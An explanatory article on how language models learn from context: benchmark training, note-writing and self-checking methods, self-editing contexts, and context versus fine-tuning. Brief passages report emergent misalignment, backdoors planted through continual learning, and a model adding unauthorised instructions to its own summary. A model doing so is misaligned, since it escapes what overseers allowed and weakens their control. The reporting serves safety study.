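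Passages with false facts helped, but most of the gain didn't depend on them. Training raised accuracy on short answers from 51.9% to 73.1% with these passages, and to 67.8% when the researchers replaced them with true ones. *Faithfulness-QA* (2026) relies entirely on passages with false facts. It swaps names in existing question sets and keeps both the original answer and the new one, so a developer can tell whether a model answered from the passage or from memory.

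This training could make a model too ready to accept what a document says. The reward always favours the answer in the passage, so the model gets no practice in rejecting a false one. Si and colleagues found that the trained models still answered factual questions about as well as before when there was no passage. This suggests that the models kept their stored knowledge, but the test didn't cover cases where a user wants the truth and the document is wrong.

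### How much of the gain is practice for the test?

Both projects that trained for CL-bench modelled their data on it. The AllSpark Team chose documents to match 16 of the benchmark's 18 subcategories and used its judge prompt word for word in reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues named the benchmark's four categories in Context-CoT's prompts but used none of its contexts or questions. A student model could therefore have learned the format of a CL-bench task, with its assigned role and long list of requirements, as well as how to learn from a document.

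Training a model on a narrow set of tasks often makes it worse at others. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that choosing pretraining data to resemble one benchmark raised the score on that benchmark but often lowered others. The AllSpark Team's tests on other benchmarks are useful for checking whether its training had a similar effect. The table shows the student's scores before training, after fine-tuning with each of two teachers, and after reinforcement learning on the Qwen-taught version.

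| Benchmark | Before | GLM-5.2 as teacher | Qwen3.8-2.4T as teacher | Qwen, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AA-LCR (reasoning over long documents) | 62.6 | 63.9 | 68.0 | 69.8 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 57.7 | 55.7 | 71.7 | 69.3 |
| MultiChallenge (long conversations) | 59.4 | 50.2 | 62.0 | 60.6 |
| ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) | 47.4 | 63.4 | 63.8 | 51.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 83.3 | 85.3 | 88.4 | 90.4 |
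| OJBench (competitive programming) | 41.4 | 46.1 | 40.5 | 37.5 |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 20.9 | 19.7 | 18.7 | 20.4 |

With Qwen3.8-2.4T as the teacher, the student improved on several tests that have little in common with CL-bench, so it learned more than the benchmark's format. But some of the improvement came from imitating a much stronger model rather than from practice with documents. With GLM-5.2 as the teacher and the same questions, the student got worse at following instructions and at long conversations. Only the gain on ARC-AGI-1 was about the same size with both teachers, and reinforcement learning then removed most of it.

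Wang and colleagues provide a more direct comparison, because they did not model their training prompts on CL-bench's categories. Reinforcement learning with rubrics raised their model's score on the benchmark by 3.3 points. The AllSpark Team, which did match its prompts to the categories, gained 3.2 points from reinforcement learning alone. The comparison is rough because the models and judges differed, but it suggests that matching the categories adds little to the gain from rubric rewards.

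No similar comparison exists for fine-tuning, which produced the largest gain. *CL-bench Life*, where fine-tuning added 4.2 points, is a partial check because its contexts are quite different but its rubrics are the same kind. The AllSpark Team could run a better check with its existing models, because it found no suitable public documents for two of CL-bench's subcategories, workflow orchestration and operational procedures. If the student improved as much on those two as on the other 16, the match between training data and benchmark would explain little of the gain.

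## Can context learning improve while the weights stay fixed?

A model can make better use of a difficult context without any training if it first does extra computation to make the context easier to work with. A person with a long rulebook might similarly take notes, test themselves on the rules and check a draft answer against them. On the full set of CL-bench tasks, such methods have raised solving rates by about three to six percentage points. The AllSpark Team's student gained more from training, but these methods also work with closed models, whose weights users can't change.

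### Notes from practice

Ctx2Skill, the method in *From Context to Skills*, produces notes on a document by writing practice tasks about it and learning from the mistakes. It uses only the document, without human help or the questions that users will ask later. One model plays every role except the Judge, which is GPT-5.1. Each of the five rounds has the same steps:

1. The Challenger reads the document and writes five tasks with rubrics.
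2. The Reasoner answers them with the document and its current notes in the prompt.
3. The Judge marks the answers. As in CL-bench, missing one rubric fails the task.
4. A Proposer works out from the failed tasks what the Reasoner's notes lack, and a Generator adds it.
5. A second Proposer and Generator use the solved tasks to update the Challenger's own notes, so that it writes harder tasks next time.

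When someone later asks about the document, the model gets both the document and the Reasoner's notes. One CL-bench context is 172,000 characters long, and less than half of it is the rulebook that governs the answer. Without notes, GPT-5.1 answered in the wrong persona, got some of the facts wrong and met 5 of 15 rubrics. It met all 15 when it was given notes that contained the order of the personas, the exact headings and an instruction to work through the rules again before answering.

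The table shows solving rates on all 1,899 CL-bench tasks. In each column, the same model wrote the notes and answered the questions.

| Notes in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11.1% | 21.1% | 18.2% |
| Written in a single pass | 12.3% | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Written in parts, then combined | 13.2% | 22.7% | 19.7% |
| Ctx2Skill | 16.5% | 25.8% | 21.4% |

Notes from a single reading add only about a point, so most of the gain seems to come from practice and correction. The researchers ran each version once, so the smaller differences in their results are unreliable.

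### Why more practice can make the notes worse

GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with the notes from the first round and 14.7% with those from the fifth. The researchers call this adversarial collapse. The Challenger keeps looking for things the Reasoner gets wrong, so its tasks drift towards extreme cases, and the notes fill up with advice that isn't needed for ordinary questions. The clearest sign is in the practice rounds with GPT-5.2, where the average task doubled in length, from 69 to 139 words, and the share that the Reasoner solved fell from 36% to 24%.

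This explanation fits GPT-4.1 less well, because its Reasoner solved slightly more of the practice tasks as the rounds went on. Its notes also grew from about 310 words to 1,700. The added length alone may have made them less useful, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

To choose the best version of the notes, the program replays old tasks. In each round it saves the failed task on which the Reasoner met the smallest share of rubrics, and the solved task with the fewest rubrics. After the last round, the Reasoner tries all the saved tasks again with each version of the notes. If a version solves $h$ of the $H$ hard tasks and $e$ of the $E$ easy ones, its score is

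$$\frac{h+1}{H+1} \times \frac{e+1}{E+1}.$$

Multiplying the two parts favours notes that help with both hard and easy tasks. With five tasks of each kind, notes that let the model solve two hard and three easy tasks score 3/6 × 4/6 = 0.33. Notes that let it solve all five hard tasks but no easy ones score 6/6 × 1/6 = 0.17.

Replay is most useful as protection against relying on the last round's notes. Without it, GPT-5.1's score fell from 25.8% to 23.0%. But with GPT-4.1, replay scored only 0.6 percentage points higher (about 11 tasks) than always using the first round's notes, so one round of practice produced most of that model's gain.

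Not updating the Challenger's notes caused the largest drop in the ablations, lowering GPT-5.1 to 22.5% and GPT-4.1 to 13.8%. The researchers conclude that the Challenger has to keep getting tougher. But GPT-4.1 scored 15.9% with notes from the first round, when the Challenger has no notes of its own, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion. Either the later notes were so bad that replay often chose wrongly, or results vary a lot from run to run.

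### Better learning or better presentation?

The notes can contain only what is in the document or the model's weights, and a model can solve almost no *CL-bench* tasks from its weights alone. In that sense, the notes only present the document better, though working out what it implies is a large part of learning from it, for people as well. It matters more whether the notes are specific to this document or just describe good exam technique, such as checking the required format.

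The researchers tested this by giving GPT-4.1 notes on a different, randomly chosen document. It scored 12.5%, compared with 11.1% without notes and 16.5% with notes on the right document. The wrong notes therefore produced about a quarter of the gain. They may also have misled the model, so general advice alone could help somewhat more. Even so, most of the gain seems to depend on knowledge of the document.

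Notes can also help a model that didn't write them. GPT-4.1 scored 16.1% with GPT-5.1's notes, almost as much as with its own. GPT-5.1 scored 23.1% with GPT-4.1's notes, two percentage points more than it scored without notes. A stronger model probably has little to learn from a weaker one's understanding of a document, so part of that benefit may come from the notes stating the rules clearly.

Two other checks make it less likely that the notes raise scores only by exploiting the test. Using GPT-5.2 instead of GPT-5.1 as the Judge during practice barely changed GPT-5.2's final score (21.2% instead of 21.4%), so the notes don't seem to depend on one judge's preferences. The researchers also compared about 12,500 practice tasks with the real ones and found no shared run of 50 words. That rules out copying long passages, but a practice task could still be a reworded version of a real one. The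 gain would still be legitimate in that case, because predicting what people will ask about a document is a reasonable way to study it.

### Checking an answer without breaking it

Other methods begin after the model receives the question. In one from Zhong and colleagues, the model lists the task's requirements, answers with the list in view, then checks its draft against each item and fixes what it missed. This raised GPT-5.1's score on CL-bench from 22.6% to 28.1%, Gemini 3 Pro's from 16.1% to 22.3% and Qwen3.5-27B's from 14.1% to 19.4%. When the lists were shuffled between tasks, GPT-5.1 did worse than with no list.

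Revision is risky when scoring is all-or-nothing, because correcting one failure achieves nothing if the model breaks another requirement in the process. To limit this risk, *ContextGuard* has the model make four lists about its own draft: requirements it has met, facts it has used correctly, things it may have missed and things that may be wrong. The model then revises the draft once, with instructions to leave everything in the first two lists unchanged. If the revision is much shorter, drops protected content or loses the required structure, the program keeps the original draft.

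The method raised the number of tasks Qwen3.5-4B solved from 183 to 263. The model solved 140 tasks it had failed before and failed 60 it had solved before. Without the two protected lists, it gained only 108 tasks and lost 88, so protecting the lists helped.

Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer freely, solved 199 tasks. It gained 74 that the first answers had failed and lost 58 that they had solved. More surprisingly, ContextGuard lost about as many, so its advantage over Self-Refine came from repairing more answers rather than breaking fewer. Without protection, ContextGuard's more thorough revisions would probably have broken more correct answers.

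Revision explains only part of the gain. ContextGuard also repeats the instructions and the question before the model writes its draft, and without this reminder the final score falls from 13.9% to 12.2%. On 57 tasks about instructional procedures, the solving rate was lower with ContextGuard, falling from 14.0% to 5.3%, a net loss of five tasks. All these scores come from a judge with 32 billion weights that marks each rubric separately, so they aren't directly comparable with scores from the official judge.

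### Playbooks and maps

If people keep asking about the same documents, a system can also learn from its earlier answers. Agentic context engineering (ACE) does this with a playbook of strategies. After each task, a model reflects on the attempt and adds short lessons to the playbook. In *PEEK*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a playbook records how to do tasks but not what the documents contain. Their system instead keeps a context map, which lists what is in the documents and where, along with important names and exact values.

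The map has a limit of 1,024 tokens. After a question, one model call picks out knowledge that could help with other questions, and a second call edits the map. If the edited map exceeds the limit, a program removes the least useful entries.

Gu and colleagues tested the map with GPT-5-mini and a Recursive Language Model (RLM), a system that keeps the document outside the prompt and lets the model search it by writing code. The table shows the results on CL-bench. The rubric column shows partial credit, and the cost is the total for the test.

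| Added to the RLM | Tasks solved | Rubrics met | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 14% | 54.5% | $1.57 |
| Earlier conversation | 12% | 51.3% | $7.42 |
| Retrieved passages | 14% | 55.6% | $1.43 |
| Summary of the context | 20% | 54.6% | $1.38 |
| ACE playbook | 20% | 53.5% | $2.63 |
| PEEK map | 26% | 63.4% | $1.88 |

All the solving rates are multiples of 2%, which suggests that the subset had only 50 tasks. If so, the map solved six more tasks than the plain RLM and three more than ACE.

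The two measures can move in opposite directions. ACE solved more tasks than the plain RLM but met a slightly smaller share of rubrics. When Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, replaced the RLM, ACE lowered the solving rate from 30% to 24% but raised the share of rubrics met from 70.4% to 73.9%. Gu and colleagues interpret the RLM result as the playbook helping with some tasks but reducing partial correctness on others. The differences are about three tasks, so chance is at least as good an explanation. The map improved both measures in all four combinations of model and software they tried, which is better evidence that it helps than any single score.

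However, the plain RLM is a weak baseline. GPT-5-mini solved 30% of the tasks with Codex and no map, so switching from the RLM to Codex helped more than adding the map to the RLM. None of the versions in the table puts the whole document in the prompt, although a typical CL-bench context would easily fit. The map may partly make up for the difficulty of reading a document through code. It helped more on OOLONG, a test of combining information from many records, where it raised scores by 23 to 34 points.

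The comparison may also be unfair to ACE, because its playbook had the same 1,024-token limit and it had no correct answers to learn from. But on Continual Learning Bench, ACE also did worse than keeping the full history.

### Models that edit their own context

An ordinary language model can only add to its context. If $c_t$ is the context at step $t$ and $f_\theta(c_t)$ is what the model writes, the next context is the old one with the new text at the end:

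$$c_{t+1} = c_t \oplus f_\theta(c_t).$$

In *Context Language Models*, Shao, Shen and colleagues (2026) let the model replace its entire context, so that $c_{t+1} = f_\theta(c_t)$. They store the context in a file that the model can edit with ordinary computer commands, and any change takes effect at the next step. If the model makes no edits, its new text goes at the end as usual.

Existing models can edit their own context without further training. In one search task, a model wrote a loop that replaced irrelevant search results with one-line notes. In another task, a model coordinating several helpers kept a scoreboard of their progress. The model edited its context 163 times and kept the context at 6,000–8,000 tokens.

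On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of answering difficult questions by searching a large collection of documents, Qwen3.6-27B scored 59.4% with context editing and a limit of 32,000 tokens. That was about six points more than with automatic summaries, the best alternative. Context editing also used 21.5% less computation. That figure includes the extra processing that editing requires, since the server normally has to reprocess everything that follows a change in the middle of the context.

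Smaller models may need training to edit their own context well. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B scored 28.8% when it edited its context and 34.7% with automatic summaries. Reinforcement learning, which does change the weights, raised these scores to 42.5% and 42.1%. After training, editing used 39% less computation than automatic summaries.

Editing helps most when context space is short. In *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (2026), a report on NVIDIA's agent software, GPT-6.1 scored 56% on a document research test when the model controlled what to condense and 21% when the software did. The context limit was 32,000 tokens, which most CL-bench contexts don't reach, so editing may help less on that benchmark.

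Letting a model rewrite its context also creates a safety problem, because a harmful instruction could persist there. Shao and colleagues cite an OpenAI report of a model that added unauthorised instructions to its own summary, which then affected its work.

### Comparisons at equal computation

Extra computation can improve answers even if it isn't spent on the context, which makes Ctx2Skill's gain the hardest to judge. If every step takes one model call, five rounds of practice take 75 calls per context and the replay takes up to 100 more. CL-bench averages 3.8 tasks per context, so Ctx2Skill uses up to 46 extra calls per task. The researchers spent about $30,000 on all their experiments, including exploratory runs, but did not compare Ctx2Skill with another use of the same computation.

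Reasoning for longer is one alternative to notes. GPT-5.1 scores 23.7% on CL-bench with high reasoning effort and no notes. Ctx2Skill raised the score from 21.1% at the default effort to 25.8%, so longer reasoning alone might give more than half of that gain. The two results come from different studies, and nobody has yet tested whether the gains from notes and high effort add together.

Zhong and colleagues' method needs much less computation, with four steps per task, and it scores 28.1% at medium effort, well above the score for high effort alone. In the most direct test, they spent the same computation on general criticism of the answer, without a list of the task's requirements, and the score returned to the baseline. This is good evidence that what the model writes down matters, as well as how much computation it uses.

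The finding that twelve existing methods gained less than a point is less conclusive, because the test may have been too small to detect a modest gain. The twelve scores are all multiples of a third of a point, which suggests a sample of 300 tasks. With a sample of that size, each score would have a standard error of about 2.4 points from chance alone.

ContextGuard uses three or four calls and Self-Refine uses three, so ContextGuard's lead of 3.4 points probably isn't due to extra computation. The PEEK map raised costs by about 20%, and nearly all of the increase came from maintaining the map.

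How much this extra computation matters depends on how often people use the document. Checking an answer takes the same computation every time, but Ctx2Skill needs to write its notes only once. If customers asked a thousand questions about a manual, 175 calls to write the notes would add less than one call for every five questions.

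## How does learning from context compare with changing the weights?

A model can use a fact in its context immediately, and can often draw conclusions from it that it would miss if it had only been fine-tuned on that fact. But what it learns from the context is lost when the context is removed, while a change to the weights lasts. Some newer methods try to get both benefits by letting a model learn from a context, then training it to behave as if the context were still there.

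### What each method costs

To make a chatbot answer questions about a 10,000-token manual, a developer can put the manual in every prompt or fine-tune the model on it. Putting it in every prompt means processing ten million tokens of manual to answer a thousand questions. The software can avoid most of this work by saving the keys and values that the attention heads computed for the manual (the KV cache). But the heads still have to compare every new token with the saved keys, and the cache takes up memory.

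The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave figures for this in June 2026, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. In Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, each token of context adds 320 kilobytes to the cache. A million tokens would therefore need 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the weights themselves. In training, the same model processed 15 trillion tokens and ended up with 70 billion 16-bit numbers, which is

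$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 16}{15 \times 10^{12}} \approx 0.075 \text{ bits per token.}$$

By this count, context takes about 35 million times as much storage per token as training. The ratio is a poor measure of knowledge, because 17 bits are enough to identify any token in a vocabulary of 131,072, and the rest of the cache holds numbers computed from the text. But it does show why keeping years of experience in an ordinary cache would take so much storage. Developers are working on ways to compress the cache.

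Fine-tuning avoids this problem, but it needs more data, as Shen and colleagues found with news stories. It can also destroy other knowledge, because the same weights store many things. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. They first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and it still affects large language models, according to *Teaching AI to learn* (2026), an overview from the AI news site Transformer.

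Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old training data with the new. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small addition to them. The most popular version, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), replaces a weight matrix $W$ with

$$W + BA,$$

where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ only a few rows. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With eight columns in $B$ and eight rows in $A$, the addition contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Transformer compares such an adapter to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

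Running separate weights for each user would also be expensive, because a server is efficient when it uses one set of weights for many conversations at once. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 needs more than 2,400 simultaneous conversations to make full use of the hardware, and that a person with a private copy might pay over a hundred times as much for the same computation. Large companies could fill a server by themselves, and small adapters would avoid much of the problem. But for an individual with one manual, putting it in the prompt is usually cheaper.

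### The same facts, learned both ways

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared how well a model could reason from facts in its context and from the same facts in its weights. They mainly used Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, and either fine-tuned it on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt. To test the model, they compared the probabilities it gave to a correct answer and several wrong ones, without listing the options in the prompt.

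The first test was of the "reversal curse", which Berglund and colleagues had described earlier. A model fine-tuned on "B's mother is A" often can't say who A's son is. The test uses invented celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the 3,600 training examples, some celebrities' names always come before their descriptions, while for others the two appear in both orders. The model is then given a description from the first group and has to pick the right name from four options.

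With the whole dataset in its context, the model got nearly all of these questions right. After fine-tuning, it got almost none right, although guessing would have scored 25%. Fine-tuning had made it more likely to choose names that came at the end of training examples, whatever the description. The near-zero score partly reflects this bias and doesn't prove that the model had stored nothing useful about the other celebrities.

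The researchers also built three datasets from nonsense words, which rule out help from pretraining:

- **Comparisons:** The model learns 100 facts such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", each in ten training examples. It then has to choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp".
- **Syllogisms:** Each of 69 examples gives two premises, such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon". The model has to pick the conclusion, "All troff are yomp", from six candidates.
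- **A web of knowledge:** A set of 2,200 short articles describes 110 categories of animals and objects, with real relationships but invented names. If "gruds" stands for dogs, "abmes" for mammals and "rony" for warm-blooded, the model has to work out that gruds are rony.

Context beat fine-tuning on all three. The advantage was large for syllogisms and smaller for comparisons. In the web of knowledge it was moderate overall, but close to zero when the only fact the model had about a category was which larger category it belonged to. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts confused the model. These tests may therefore understate how well the model could do with a better choice of documents.

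Fine-tuning also helped with some reasoning. The fine-tuned model did better than chance on syllogisms, perhaps because some valid conclusions follow familiar word patterns. It also beat chance on reversals in the web of knowledge, where other facts could help. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" has a second way to infer that eagles are birds. The reversal curse therefore seems to be strongest for isolated facts.

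### Adding the inferences to the training data

If a model can draw a conclusion in context but not after fine-tuning, a developer can have it write down the conclusion and add that to the training data. To do this, Lampinen and colleagues asked a model to rephrase and reverse each sentence. They also gave it the whole training set, pointed to one document, and asked what followed from that document together with the others. Then they fine-tuned on the original documents and the new text.

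This made fine-tuning about as good as context on the celebrity test, and better on many of the other tests. It even helped with rephrased versions of facts that were already in the training data. Training took more computation, but afterwards the model could answer without the documents.

The method puts reversed facts into the training data rather than teaching a model to reverse facts in general, so it works best when the developer can guess what kinds of conclusion people will need. The category with only one known fact remained hard. Still, the result strongly suggests that part of fine-tuning's weakness comes from the data, and that a model's own learning from context can supply some of what is missing. The main model is now several generations old, so the size of the gap may have changed.

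### A map the model can't use

The documents in these tests state the facts directly. A model may have more trouble with knowledge that the context only implies. In the word grids that Lepori and colleagues used, for example, the only clue to the layout is a random walk from word to word. Park and colleagues (2024) introduced that test and found that a model's hidden states can come to reflect a layout that exists only in the prompt.

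Lepori and colleagues also used lines of words, for which the prompt lists neighbouring pairs instead of a walk. To measure how well a model has picked up a layout, they average its recent hidden states for each word and compare neighbours with other pairs. If $h_i$ is the average state for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 for neighbours and 0 otherwise, the measure is

$$E = \frac{\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,j} \lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}.$$

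As an example, three words lie on a line, and the hidden state of each is a single number. If the numbers from left to right are 0, 1 and 2, the squared distances between neighbours add up to 2 and those between all pairs add up to 6, so $E$ is 2/6, or 0.33. If the numbers are 0, 2 and 1, $E$ is 5/6, or 0.83. A lower $E$ means that the states fit the layout better.

The value generally fell as the context grew, though in a few cases the pattern appeared and later broke down. Even with a longer walk, the models still had trouble continuing it in their reply, although only a few formatting tokens separated the walk from the reply.

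If the rule is to move one place down, the models' accuracy of about 40% on the smaller grid is barely better than the 33% they would score by naming any neighbour at random. If the rule is to move two places down, the same accuracy is better evidence of some understanding, because those pairs never appear next to each other in the walk. The models may have made errors because the words' hidden states fitted the grid less well in the examples of the rule than they had during the walk. Lepori and colleagues call this knowledge of the grid "inert" because the model has it but doesn't use it for the new task.

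The reasoning models GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and their smaller versions had a related problem. They did better than the open models on lines, but their accuracy collapsed on grids. When the prompt listed each word's position, both Gemini models were almost perfect, so they could learn the rule. They were also fairly good at recognising that a walk came from a grid of a certain size. They mostly struggled to work out a usable map from the walk. Removing their written reasoning lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores but sometimes raised those of the smaller Flash, so reasoning at length didn't reliably help. Much stronger models have since replaced all of these.

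This study limits how far Lampinen and colleagues' result extends. Context seems to work well when the model has to combine a few stated facts, and less well when it has to build an overall picture from many small observations. Nobody fine-tuned a model on the walks, though, so the study doesn't show that changing the weights would work better. De Wynter's study also suggests that learning from context can be narrow, since accuracy fell as the questions became less like the examples.

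### Harmful lessons

Both kinds of learning can also generalise too far. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of harmful answers, such as insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Afonin and colleagues (2025) found that narrow harmful examples in the prompt can have the same effect without changing the weights.

A harmful context affects one conversation, and deleting it removes the cause, whereas a harmful change to the weights affects every later conversation, though a developer can test the new weights before releasing them. If a model kept updating its weights after release, users could influence it and the influence would last. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for such a model. Patel's *8 Predictions* adds that someone could plant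 a backdoor through ordinary use, and suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead of a single check before release.

### Moving context into the weights

Context distillation trains a model to answer without a context as it would have answered with it. The teacher and the student start as the same model, but only the teacher sees the context $C$. In a version called on-policy self-distillation, the student writes an answer $y$ to a question $x$, and training reduces

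$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\phi(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid C, x, y_{<t}),\; p_\phi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big).$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are the weights of the teacher and the student, $y_{<t}$ is the answer so far, and $D$ measures how much the two sets of probabilities for the next token differ. Suppose the coffee machine's manual leads the teacher to give "descale" a probability of 90% at some point in an answer, and the student gives it 5%. Training raises the student's probability towards 90%, and later the student can give the same advice without the manual.

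Simple fine-tuning on everything in the context would teach the student model to reproduce the wording of the manual or the transcript of a working day. Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough* that distillation concentrates on what changes the model's answers, which is closer to what a person learns from a day's work. Distillation also needs no automatic test of whether an answer is right, and it gives the student feedback on every token, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often gives one score for a whole attempt.

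But the feedback becomes less useful after the student makes a mistake, because the teacher is then judging the continuation of an answer it would never have started. One proposed fix is for the teacher to rewrite the answer from the mistake onwards. A more basic limit is that the student can learn only what the teacher got from the context. If the teacher misses the airspace rule in a drone manual, the student will miss it too. Mehta and colleagues' first round of training was a kind of context distillation, in which the teacher was the same model with written feedback in its prompt. It produced only a small gain.

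Test-time training changes a model's weights while it works on its input, as some ARC Prize entrants do for each puzzle. Google's Titans design builds this into the model by running a small memory module beside the main network. The module updates its own weights whenever it predicts the text badly. The main network stays frozen, so it can't forget what it learned in pretraining.

Google later extended this approach in Nested Learning, where some layers change quickly and others slowly. HOPE, a model built this way, beat standard transformers on several benchmarks. But it had at most 1.3 billion weights, and the benchmarks did not test whether it could learn new skills in realistic settings. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that such models are "probably just making the model forget a little bit less".

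Patel also imagines a more ambitious form of test-time training, which *The next big breakthrough* calls dreaming. After a work session, a model would build simulations of the job and practise in them. Ctx2Skill already does something similar by writing practice tasks about a document, but it saves the lessons as notes, whereas a dreaming model would save them in its weights. The idea has worked in Atari games, which are much easier to simulate than an office. EfficientZero, a program that plays dozens of imagined games for each real step, would probably beat a human novice at an Atari game after two hours of experience.

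Distillation and dreaming both require a training run for every new context. A hypernetwork would avoid this. It is a second network that reads a document and produces a small weight change, such as a LoRA adapter, for the main model. Its developers train it in advance on many documents, rewarding adapters that make the main model answer as though it had read the text. Dherin and colleagues' result on implicit weight updates suggests why this is difficult. The weight change that exactly reproduces a context's effect depends on the question, but a hypernetwork has to produce a single adapter that works for every question someone might ask.

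### Can long contexts and notes replace continual learning?

Continual learning means that a model keeps improving from experience after its release, as an employee does. Patel argued in a June essay (Dwarkesh Podcast, 2025) that today's methods can't provide it. He had spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools to edit transcripts, choose clips and help with essays. The models were fairly good at each task but did not get better over time.

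The models did learn within a session. After Patel had rewritten several bad paragraphs of an essay, a model would begin to suggest good ones, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended. Summaries didn't solve the problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, would sometimes undo an improvement after condensing its context because the summary had left out the reason for the change.

Patel compares learning from context to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving written notes to the next. No beginner will play well just from reading the notes, however good they become. Patel therefore thinks that if AI progress had stopped in 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar jobs would have disappeared. Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn on the job as easily as a person.

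The saxophone analogy is a stronger argument against notes than against long contexts. A beginner who reads earlier students' notes has none of their experience, but a model with its full history has the record of what it tried and what happened. Playing the saxophone also depends on physical skills that text conveys badly, whereas much office work consists of text. On Continual Learning Bench, keeping the full history often beat memory systems, which supports both Patel's doubts about notes and the case for longer contexts.

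Researchers at Anthropic were more optimistic. Trenton Bricken had told Patel that office jobs are so valuable, and data about them so easy to collect, that companies could automate them within five years even without new algorithms. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be less difficult than it seems, and Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026, as Transformer reports.

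In *We are near the end of the exponential* (February 2026), Amodei told Patel that trained models are already "very good at learning and adapting" within a context of a million tokens, and that the only obstacle to longer contexts is the cost of running the models. He places this kind of learning somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning.

Patel had doubts about this because the laboratories pay for training environments that teach models to use a browser or Excel. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) asks why they do so if a model that learns like a person is close, since such a model could learn those skills at work. Amodei answered in the interview that the environments are not meant to cover every skill. Training on a wide range of internet text had taught GPT-2 to handle many kinds of text, and Amodei expects training on a wide range of tasks to have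 a similar effect. Klissarov and colleagues found that practice on mathematics improved learning in mazes and word games, which gives Amodei's expectation some support on a small scale.

Two people outside the laboratories replied to the original essay. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, argued that reinforcement learning could resemble how people learn at work, by noticing what went well and adjusting. Current models are worse than people at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but Greenblatt thinks these are differences of degree and are shrinking. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, agreed that current models lack continual learning. He expected it by the end of 2028, because he expected AI to be speeding up AI research by then.

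By June 2026, Patel was taking the case for long contexts more seriously. If a new employee needs six months to become useful, a large enough context window could hold those six months of experience. *The next big breakthrough* gives several reasons why that wouldn't be enough. The cache would grow with every user and every task. People also don't remember each working day word for word, and compressing experience seems to help them see general patterns. What a model learned in one company's context would not improve the next version of the model, even though a laboratory uses a third to a half of its computation to serve users.

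Some models already learn from their users, but they learn a single task from all users combined. Cursor updates its code-completion model on more than 400 million requests a day, all to predict which edits programmers will accept. One company's files and habits provide far less data, and that is where learning from context has its biggest advantage. The founders of Engram, a company working on memory for AI, argue in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* that models should combine notes with memory trained into the weights, just as people use both notes and memory. They have a commercial interest in that view, but the drawbacks of each method make it plausible. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, goes further in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He argues that agents must learn continuously and calls catastrophic forgetting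 "totally curable".

### What Patel changed their mind about

In December 2025, Patel wrote for the Dwarkesh Podcast that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. Patel announced the change on November 13 and attributed it mainly to the speed of progress in mathematics. Like mathematics, AI research has many results that a computer can check, so Patel expects models to become very good at it soon.

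This is a new view of how quickly the problem will be solved, but Patel still thinks the problem exists. Eleven days later, Patel repeated in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less productive. Patel said of GPT-6, "It can solve Millennium Prize problems, but it can't be my video editor." Patel expects automated research to make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce systems that can learn such jobs. Kokotajlo gave a similar reply in 2025. Patel's forecast is not evidence that long contexts can substitute for such learning, because it assumes that human or AI researchers will find something better.

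One of Patel's examples already looks doubtful. Patel says a key difference between people and current AI is how quickly people master an unfamiliar video game. But GPT-6 Astra learned the ARC-AGI-3 games from its context, usually in fewer actions than the median human tester. A level of such a game still takes far less time than a job. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test whether a model can learn one channel's style from months of comments and corrections, as a video editor would have to.
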